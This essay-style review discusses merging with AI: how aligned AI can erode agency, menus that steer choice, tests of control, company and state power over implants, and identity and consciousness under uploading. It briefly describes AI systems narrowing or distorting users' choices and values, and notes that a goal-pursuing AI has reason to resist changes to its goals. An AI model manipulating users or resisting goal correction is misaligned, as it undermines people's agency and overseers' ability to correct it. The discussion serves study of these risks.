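Gutoreva and colleagues argue that when an AI is embedded in someone's thinking, safety has to come from how the person and the AI regulate each other, rather than from outside control of the AI as a separate agent. They reason that AI influences what people notice before they begin to think about it, so ordinary oversight comes too late. This is a good reason to study the pair as well as the AI. But mutual regulation works only if the AI lets the person regulate it, and the researchers concede that nobody has tested their framework directly.

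### Losing agency to an aligned AI

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that even if engineers build an AI that does only what its user intends, the user could lose agency, because the AI would influence those intentions.

By agency they mean that a person will still have options in the future, preferably many, that are good for her. This differs from the capacity to form, pursue and revise goals, but it is related, since there is little point in revising a goal if nothing else is left to choose. They measure it as a sum:

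F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)

Each g is a goal open to her, and f scores each goal by how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. For example, a student with three possible careers that each score 5 has a total of 15. An AI recommends a course that raises one career's score to 14 and lowers the other two to 1 each. The total rises to 16, which is an improvement by this measure, although she has nearly lost two of the three options.

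To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues use a penalty factor, which multiplies the score of any goal that gets worse. If the factor is zero, the two damaged careers add nothing to the total, which falls to 14, and the course counts as a loss. They propose that an AI should choose actions by estimating how much its user would approve and adding this measure of agency for everyone affected. With a severe enough penalty, no economic gain could make up for a lost option.

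They also ran a simulation to see how options might disappear. A simulated person chose 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. In the simplest version, the rewards were a guaranteed 1 point, a 25% chance of 4, a 10% chance of 10, and a 1% chance of 100. An AI that only observed the choices still ranked some options above others, because lucky streaks distorted its estimates. Over ten runs, it ranked the four options first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively.

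In the next version, random influences from the world changed how much the person valued each option, and she kept choosing all four. Then the researchers added an AI that recommended the option it thought she valued most and slightly increased how much she valued it. The nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but she ended up choosing almost nothing else.

A tiny nudge can do this because random influences mostly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. If each random influence moves a value up or down by 1 point, the typical drift after 10,000 steps is about 100 points. A nudge of 0.005 points at every step adds 50 points. The AI also favours whichever option is ahead, so an early lead tends to grow.

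Giving the AI only the person's original values slowed the narrowing but didn't stop it. Limiting how far the AI could shift any value kept more of the options in use, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

The simulation can't show how strongly real AI systems influence people, and the simulated person could not get bored, notice the pattern or ask a friend. She also ended up with more reward than she had without the AI, at least by her altered values. Whether she lost anything depends on whether the options a person doesn't take still matter. A concert violinist has usually given up most other careers and may not regret it. But the violinist had reasons for choosing music, whereas the simulated person's options disappeared because one of them happened to be ahead.

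Recent evidence suggests that AI can influence people much more than a tiny nudge would. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Those systems were trying to persuade, which an aligned AI might not do.

Some people hand over their judgement without being persuaded to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. Some users had the AI write entire messages to people close to them and apparently sent them word for word. Users also gave higher ratings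 to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so training an AI to please people could make the problem worse.

### Choosing from a menu

A person can also lose control by choosing freely from a list an AI has drawn up. Suppose a woman of 50 loses her job and asks her AI how to spend the next ten years. The plan depends on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether to sell her house, retrain or move abroad. That allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible plans, so picking one takes 10 bits of information. The AI considers all 1,024 and shows her four.

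| Step | Plans left | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The AI draws up the menu | 4 of 1,024 | 8 |
| The woman chooses | 1 of 4 | 2 |

She made the final decision, which may feel momentous, but the AI supplied four-fifths of the information that determined the outcome.

Her share could be smaller still. Choosing among four plans supplies 2 bits only if each is equally likely. If the AI presents one so attractively that she is 97% likely to take it, with a 1% chance for each of the others, her choice supplies on average:

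−(0.97 × log₂ 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 × log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.24 bits

A small share isn't necessarily a problem. The woman's sister, who has known her all her life, could reduce the same 1,024 plans to four, and nobody would think the woman had lost control. The woman hates the cold, so her sister leaves out the plans that involve moving to Norway. If she had loved the cold, her sister might have kept them. Her wishes shaped the list, so they helped determine all ten answers, even though she chose among only four plans.

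An estate agent who earns a commission might draw up a different menu, in which every plan begins with selling the house. The owner still supplies 2 bits by choosing a plan, but her wishes no longer affect whether she sells. Counting the bits in her choice can't distinguish the two menus.

Being predictable doesn't mean losing control either. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that an AI might be said to pre-empt someone's agency if it could predict her future actions well enough, perhaps more than 30% of the time. That threshold seems much too low. A waiter who knows that a regular customer is vegetarian can predict that she will order the only dish without meat, but she still orders it because of what she wants.

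Delegating to the sister is safe partly because the woman can check what the sister chose. She can ask why Norway isn't on the list and understand the answer, or she can ask someone else. A far more capable AI might have reasons she couldn't follow, and nobody has time to read 1,020 rejected plans.

She could look at a random sample of the rejected plans. If she would have preferred one in ten of them to anything on the menu, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of those. But if the AI left out only one plan that she would have loved, the sample would probably miss it. She could also change one of her stated wishes and see whether the menu changes, though this test works only if the AI doesn't recognise it and behave differently.

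A thinking module would make both checks harder, because the four plans might just occur to her. Ordinary thinking also works like this to some extent. People don't see the ideas their brains discard before those ideas become conscious, and they don't usually feel that this takes away their control. But a lifetime of her own experience shaped her brain's filter, and no company can replace it overnight.

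### What makes a choice someone's own

Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice someone's own, so they would reach different conclusions about a merged mind. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people act of their own free will when they are moved by a desire that they want to be moved by. An addict who hates his craving does not take the drug freely, but one who is glad of it does, even if he could not have resisted. By this standard, if an AI gave a woman the desire to learn Greek and she was pleased to have it, the desire would be hers.

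But a device that could give her a desire might also be able to make her approve of it. She would then pass Frankfurt's test, which concerns how her desires fit together now, not where they came from. Someone who thinks she has still been manipulated has to look at the history of the desire as well.

Other philosophers emphasise responsiveness to reasons. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it would respond to good reasons for acting differently. A driver who would brake for a child meets this standard, unlike one having a seizure. A merged mind might meet it very well, because its AI part could notice reasons that a person would miss.

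But it matters which part responds to reasons. Suppose a scan shows that a woman merged with an AI has a weak heart, and the AI cancels her climbing holiday before she hears about it. The merged system responded to a good reason, but she didn't. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process behind a decision be the person's own, which involves taking responsibility for it. She might take responsibility for the decisions of an AI she knows well, but that would be difficult if the company behind it changed it every month.

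In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that parts of a mind can lie outside the head. They describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. They argue that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs and trusts it automatically. By that standard, an AI module could be part of its user's mind, and asking whether the user or the AI was steering would be a mistake, because the AI would be part of the user.

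This argument is the most favourable to a merger, and Gutoreva and colleagues build on it. But Otto wrote the notebook himself, and it doesn't reach conclusions or decide which pages he sees. Even if a module belongs to her mind, she may not control it, just as a man's fear of spiders is part of his mind but can still keep him out of his cellar.

### Can the person refuse, disconnect, understand and change the goals?

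Together, these theories suggest some practical tests of whether a merged person is in control, though none of them settles the matter by itself. If she has to approve of her desires, she must be able to judge them without the device and refuse the ones she dislikes. If she has to respond to reasons, she must understand enough to respond to them. And if agency includes revising her goals, she must be able to change what the AI is working towards.

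| | Chatbot on a screen | Speech implant | AI module that takes part in thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a suggestion | Yes | Yes, by correcting the sentence | Only if the user can tell which thoughts came from it |
| Disconnect | Yes | Yes, but at the cost of speech | Hard if work and memory depend on it |
| Understand the output | Often | Yes, the user knows what he meant | Doubtful for plans beyond the user's ability |
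| Change the goals | Partly, within limits set by the maker | The goal is simply to say what he means | Depends on the design and the maker |

To steer, a person must be able to refuse the AI's advice without severe consequences. A lawyer whose firm fires anyone who overrules the AI can refuse its advice, but she probably won't do so often.

Disconnecting gives a merged woman a chance to think without the AI's influence. The Dutch doctors did something similar when they switched off their patient's stimulator before asking him what he wanted. She could spend a week each year without her module and then decide whether she still agreed with its plans, though she might not understand them without it. She should also be the one who decides whether to disconnect or stay connected, since Rita Leggett lost her implant although she wanted to keep it.

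A patient can consent to an operation without knowing how the anaesthetic works, provided that she knows what it is likely to do to her and can find out afterwards whether that was true. A person could approve an AI's plan on the same terms, without understanding it completely. This works best for plans whose results appear soon, and it helps little with decisions that she can't reverse.

The person's most important power is the power to change the AI's goals. Without it, she could refuse many of the AI's suggestions and the AI might still keep working towards something she didn't want. It is also the hardest power to guarantee, because an AI pursuing a goal has a reason to resist any change to that goal.

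Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. Little divergence would be ambiguous, because someone who always agrees with her AI may have an excellent AI or may have stopped thinking for herself. Researchers could learn more by occasionally giving her a bad suggestion and seeing whether she rejects it, though they would need her permission first.

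### Control by the maker or the state

An AI that passes all these tests could fail them after a software update. Whoever can change the AI has some control over the merged mind, and that will usually be the company that made the AI.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the law to impose a doctor's or lawyer's duties on AI that interprets brain signals, and they also propose building those duties into the software. Their example is a paralysed person reaching for an object with a robotic arm. The device might detect brain activity that prepares the movement before the person is aware of intending it, and software built only for speed could start the arm then. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would let the arm get ready but not move until the conscious intention appeared. A second AI, the guardian model, would enforce this rule. The system would also check regularly that its reading of unconscious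 signals still matched what the person consciously did.

The duty of loyalty would rule out the estate agent's kind of menu, and a duty of candour would require the company to disclose conflicts of interest. A guardian model is less reassuring if the same company trains it, since one mistake or dishonest decision could affect both systems. Outside inspectors would need to be able to test the guardian model.

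A government could be more dangerous than a company, because it can change the law. Rafferty (2021) argues that BCIs could make a worldwide totalitarian regime more likely and help it last indefinitely. Dictators are vulnerable to dissent from within, and ordinary surveillance can't reveal what a careful official thinks. Devices that read the brain might expose him, and devices that write to it might punish or prevent disloyal thoughts. Companies would have commercial reasons to collect brain data, and governments already demand data from technology companies, even in democracies.

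Existing devices can't do this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that decoding someone's thoughts takes a lot of training and cooperation, which dissidents would be unlikely to provide. Rafferty cites broad agreement among BCI researchers that the technology would soon be on the market, but Neuralink's trials still admit only patients. But a regime might not need an accurate device. If people believed that an implant could detect disloyalty, many would try not to have disloyal thoughts, and the police could arrest the rest on bad evidence.

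If merging became popular, the state would not have to force implants on anyone, because people would already have bought them to keep their jobs. Reliable mind-reading could also have good uses, such as letting national leaders prove that they had no secret weapons programme, but the leaders would have to agree to be examined.

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought and to require explicit consent for the use of neurotechnology. It also warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity and advises against non-medical use by children. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so its effect depends on national laws.

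National laws would offer little protection against the kind of government that Rafferty fears. A company could owe its users every duty that a lawyer owes a client and still have to hand over their recordings if the police demanded them. One safeguard is to process the signals inside the implant and then delete them, so that the company has no recordings to hand over. Another is to leave out the hardware for writing to the brain unless a patient needs it, because a new government could repeal a law quickly but would have to operate on people to add the hardware.

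## Would the person who merged still exist and be conscious?

Safeguards against companies and governments assume there is still a person to protect. A merged system might run a business, answer emails and remember birthdays even if the woman who agreed to the merger no longer existed or the system felt nothing. In either case, if she merged to keep her agency, the merger would have failed, however well the system performed.

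Today's implants leave nearly all of the brain in place, but keeping up with AI might require replacing much more of it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sees four options for people in a world with far more intelligent machines: they could die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves, which he calls integration. He thinks many people would find living apart unattractive. Living as inferiors might be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster, and it would make human lives less significant. He prefers integration, but expects that people who want to match the machines in the long run will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". They could do this by uploading, either replacing the brain bit by bit or scanning it and running the result on a computer.

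### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that merging with AI could end someone's life even if the surgery went perfectly. *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, describes two ways this could happen. First, microchips might be unable to support consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as tasting coffee or feeling pain. Someone who replaced the parts of her brain responsible for consciousness with chips would then become what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Second, even if chips can support consciousness, the conscious being that remains after many changes might be somebody else.

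Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Whether she should buy it depends on her essential properties, the ones she must keep to exist. She could lose her hair and still exist, but knowingly giving up an essential property would be "tantamount to suicide".

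Philosophers disagree about what those properties are. If she is essentially her brain, Merge kills her. If she is a soul, she survives only if the soul stays with the new hardware. If she is her memories, beliefs and character, she could survive as long as Merge preserves them. Some philosophers deny that there is a self at all, which would mean Merge has no self to destroy.

Many supporters of uploading hold a version of the psychological view that Schneider calls patternism. On this view, a person is the pattern of information processing in her brain, much like a program that could run on different hardware. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years, although the water is always new.

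Schneider's objection draws on Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The copying works and the android takes over his legal identity, but Jake is still lying in the scanner with his tumour. Both have the same pattern, so a patternist would have to say that both are Jake, even though there are two of them and only one has the tumour. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. A patternist could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, as the man in the scanner does, but then uploading would only produce a replacement.

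This objection is strong against copying but weaker against a merger that changes one brain gradually, because no second Jake ever appears. Turner and Schneider also argue that a program is abstract, like an equation, while a mind exists in time and causes things to happen. A patternist could reply that she means a running program, which also exists in time and has effects, as when a game drains a laptop's battery.

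Turner and Schneider recommend humility about these questions. They provisionally advise people to avoid enhancements that replace brain tissue with chips, and to prefer biological ones.

### Could consciousness survive gradual replacement?

Chalmers is more optimistic. He imagines a man called Dave, whose surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month with silicon circuits that respond to every signal exactly as the old tissue did. After 100 months, none of the original tissue is left. Because the circuits work the same way, Dave behaves as he would have without the surgery and still says he is conscious.

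If the silicon Dave experiences nothing, his consciousness must have disappeared along the way. Suppose it vanished all at once in month 62. The surgeons could have divided that month's operation into smaller and smaller steps, until each step replaced a single neuron. One of those replacements would then have ended all his experience, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.

The other possibility is that Dave's consciousness faded. By month 50, he might see only in black and white, yet he would still describe the red of a sunset and believe what he was saying. Chalmers doubts that someone who thinks and acts normally could be so wrong about his own experience, so he concludes that Dave would most probably remain fully conscious throughout.

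People can be badly wrong about their own experience, though. Some patients who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture, whereas Dave makes no mistakes. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue could accept that Dave's experience fades without his noticing, and no observation of his behaviour would prove her wrong. Chalmers concedes that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but adds that the same is true of neurons.

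His argument also covers only exact substitutes. A merger is supposed to make Dave think differently, so his behaviour would change, and the argument couldn't rule out that his experience had changed or faded too.

### When does Dave stop being Dave?

Even if the silicon Dave is conscious, he might not be the same person who consented to the procedure. The main theories of personal identity disagree about this, and some treat gradually replacing his brain differently from scanning it, destroying it and starting a digital copy.

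| What Dave's survival requires | Replacing 1% a month | Scanning, destroying and copying |
|---|---|---|
| His living brain | He ends somewhere along the way | He ends |
| Continuity of memory and character | He survives, if the circuits are conscious | He probably survives, if the copy is conscious |
| The same pattern and a continuous path through space | He probably survives if the circuits stay in his skull | He ends |
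| The same soul | It depends on whether the soul stays | It depends on whether the soul moves |
| Nothing, because there is no self | There was never anyone to survive | There was never anyone to survive |

Someone who thinks Dave is his living brain has trouble saying when he stops existing. No single operation removes more than 1% of his brain, and if replacing one neuron could kill him, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing everyone. They could answer that survival comes in degrees, so Dave dies slowly, as a heap of sand can disappear one grain at a time. Chalmers asks why they should call this dying, given that the matter in everybody's brain changes over the years.

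Next he speeds up the process. If Dave can survive replacement over years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, then seconds, and finally all at once. The same reasoning also works in reverse. If instant replacement kills Dave and speed makes no difference, gradual replacement kills him too. One could also argue that the intermediate stages matter. A ship seems to remain the same ship if its owner replaces one plank a month, but a new ship built to the same design seems to be a different one.

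Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain and start a copy. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 34% leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17% towards a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate out of new matter, and 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. When Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 and asked about uploading itself, about twice as many philosophers chose death as survival.

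### Parfit: does it have to be the same person?

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people worry too much about identity. Suppose surgeons put each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with her memories and character. She can't be both patients, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be her. Yet this seems far better for her than dying. Parfit concluded that what matters is a psychological connection to someone in the future, even if that person isn't strictly her.

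For a merger, the question then becomes how much of her is left. Parfit distinguished direct connections, such as remembering a particular day, from a chain of overlapping ones. Suppose a merged woman keeps 99% of her memories, aims and traits from each month to the next, and never regains any she has lost. The share of the original left after 100 months is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

After 20 years it is about 9%. Each stage is strongly connected to the next, but the first and last have little in common. She has survived if continuity from stage to stage is enough, but if direct connections matter, most of what she cared about preserving is gone.

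Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete change in how she thinks, provided that each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. He may be right, but surviving in this way guarantees little about her agency. After 20 years, the merged system could be excellent at achieving its goals even though hardly any of them came from her.

Ordinary life changes people too. A woman of 70 may share few aims with the girl she was at 10, but she doesn't mourn the girl as dead. Losing old aims isn't always bad, so how a person loses them also matters.

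### An extension built like a brain

A device that works like the brain might preserve more of the person. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that would grow together with the original. They think most of the cortex uses variations of one basic method, because the cortex can adapt to unfamiliar signals. For example, when a device turns pictures into touches on the tongue, a user first feels tickling and later something like seeing. Engineers might therefore need to copy one method rather than hundreds.

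Areas of the cortex constantly compete over how to interpret incoming information. Signals from neighbouring areas influence the outcome, so at any moment most areas tend to represent the same thing. Sotala and Valpola expect an exocortex to become part of the mind if it follows the same rules and has enough connections to affect the result. The brain and exocortex would first have to learn what each other's signals mean, which would probably take months or years. As the person aged and her brain failed, the exocortex could take over its work, until she existed only in the exocortex. Other parts of the brain would need separate replacements.

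The proposal is still speculative. Its main purpose is to join people to one another, not to AI, and it doesn't explain why this activity produces experience. About 200 to 250 million fibres connect the two halves of a brain. Sotala and Valpola estimate that joining two minds would take at least millions of connections, far more than the electrodes in Neuralink's implant.

An exocortex would avoid a problem Schneider raises about a different device. *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's* describes her essay on a Greg Egan story in which a chip called the jewel learns from birth to imitate its owner's brain. Once the imitation is perfect, the brain and the jewel are both candidates for being the owner, as there were two Jakes. An exocortex shares the brain's work instead of duplicating it, so there would only ever be one candidate.

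But the owner of an exocortex might not notice if something went wrong. Sotala and Valpola expect that having it do some of her thinking "would not feel like anything in particular", because people aren't aware of where in the brain their thoughts occur. If so, feeling no different would be poor evidence that nothing important had changed.

### Changes of values

In 2002, the British engineer Kevin Warwick had an array of electrodes implanted in a nerve in his arm. The following year, in *Cyborg Morals, Cyborg Values, Cyborg Ethics*, he worried that people with brains linked to machines would hold different values from other people, and that ordinary humans might not matter much to them. If he is right, a merger could save the people who merged and still leave everyone else in the position of the gorillas.

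Different values aren't necessarily worse. Suppose an implant helps a farmer understand how his pigs feel, and he stops keeping them in crates. He endorses the change if he understands what caused it, can judge it without the device, and would still choose it. The change is imposed if it bypasses his judgement, even if he is happy afterwards. Sotala and Yampolskiy give an extreme example in which a machine told to satisfy people's preferences alters their brains so that they want only what is easy to provide. A woman who had hoped to cure malaria might then want only to watch clouds, and her contentment wouldn't show that she had agreed to the change.

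Asking her in advance isn't a perfect test either, since some people dread having children and later can't imagine life without them. It would help to ask her again with the device switched off, as the Dutch doctors asked their patient. *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, an online dialogue between mishka and Helm-Burger, discusses repeated breaks of this kind. mishka thinks people should insist on being able to disconnect, but is still very uncertain what sort of hybrid would result.

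Competition can change people's values without anyone forcing them to change. Nathan Helm-Burger imagines a digital person who edits himself to be more motivated to work because his rivals are doing the same. The new version cares slightly less about his friends, so he minds the next edit less. Every version might approve of the next, even though the first would be horrified by the last. To notice how far he had drifted, he would have to compare himself with a record of his original values, not just with the previous version, and he would have to still care enough to check.

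### An economy with nobody in it

Sotala and Valpola point out that uploads who care less about staying the same person could have an advantage. If the best worker in a profession were a tenth of a percent better than the next best, and didn't mind being copied, employers might fill the whole profession with his copies. Minds willing to combine with others could spread in the same way, until few people cared about personal identity.

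In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how competition might eliminate consciousness too. Like the human minds in Moravec's market, the uploads he imagined cut their costs by paying specialised modules to do more and more of their thinking. Eventually, only the modules might be left, trading with one another. The economy could be richer and more complex than any before it, with no conscious being left to enjoy it.

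Bostrom presented the scenario as a possibility, not a forecast. It assumes that minds can be divided into modules that work with standard connections, that a collection of modules is more efficient than a whole mind, and that neither the modules nor the systems they form are conscious. It also assumes competition so fierce that no one can keep an inner life that takes a lot of resources to maintain. Any of these assumptions could be false. Perhaps consciousness helps coordinate the parts of a mind, in which case the most efficient systems would keep it.

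Chalmers's argument about Dave does little to rule this out. If Dave stays conscious, it is because the circuits preserve the organisation of his brain, whereas hiring modules changes the organisation of an upload's mind. Someone could therefore believe that Dave survives and still expect Bostrom's uploads to disappear gradually as they hire more modules.

Bostrom proposes global coordination, because restraint by a few individuals wouldn't be enough. It would come through what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, and it might tax minds that aren't conscious and subsidise those that are. It would have to act before the modules had outcompeted conscious minds, and it would need a way to tell which minds were conscious and enough power to enforce its rules everywhere. If a regime like the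 one Rafferty fears gained that power, no rival would be left to oppose it.

### What could evidence settle?

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Engineers could find out whether a circuit can reproduce everything a neuron does, which Chalmers assumes, and whether an artificial cortex can learn to work with a living one. Psychologists could follow implant users for years and measure how their values change. Economists could observe whether systems of separate modules outperform integrated minds.

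Consciousness is harder to test. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Artificial You*, a review of Schneider's book, discusses replacing part of a patient's brain with a chip. If she stayed conscious, that could indicate that machines made of such chips might be conscious too. But researchers would have to rely largely on what she told them. If she reported that half her vision had gone blank, they would know something was wrong. If she reported no change, they still couldn't be sure, because a chip that was a perfect substitute would make her say that whether or not she still consciously saw anything. Nobody yet has a good theory of consciousness in ordinary brains, which might make one answer more likely.

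More facts may not settle the question of identity. Dave's wife and brother could know everything about his circuits, memories and experiences in month 100 and still disagree. She might think he had survived because he remembered their wedding, while his brother might think he had died because his brain was gone. Chalmers doesn't know whether they would be disagreeing about a further fact or there would be nothing more to know. He predicts that most people will accept gradual uploading as survival once their friends have gone through it and seem the same. He may well be right, but a replacement who sincerely believed he was Dave would convince people just as easily.
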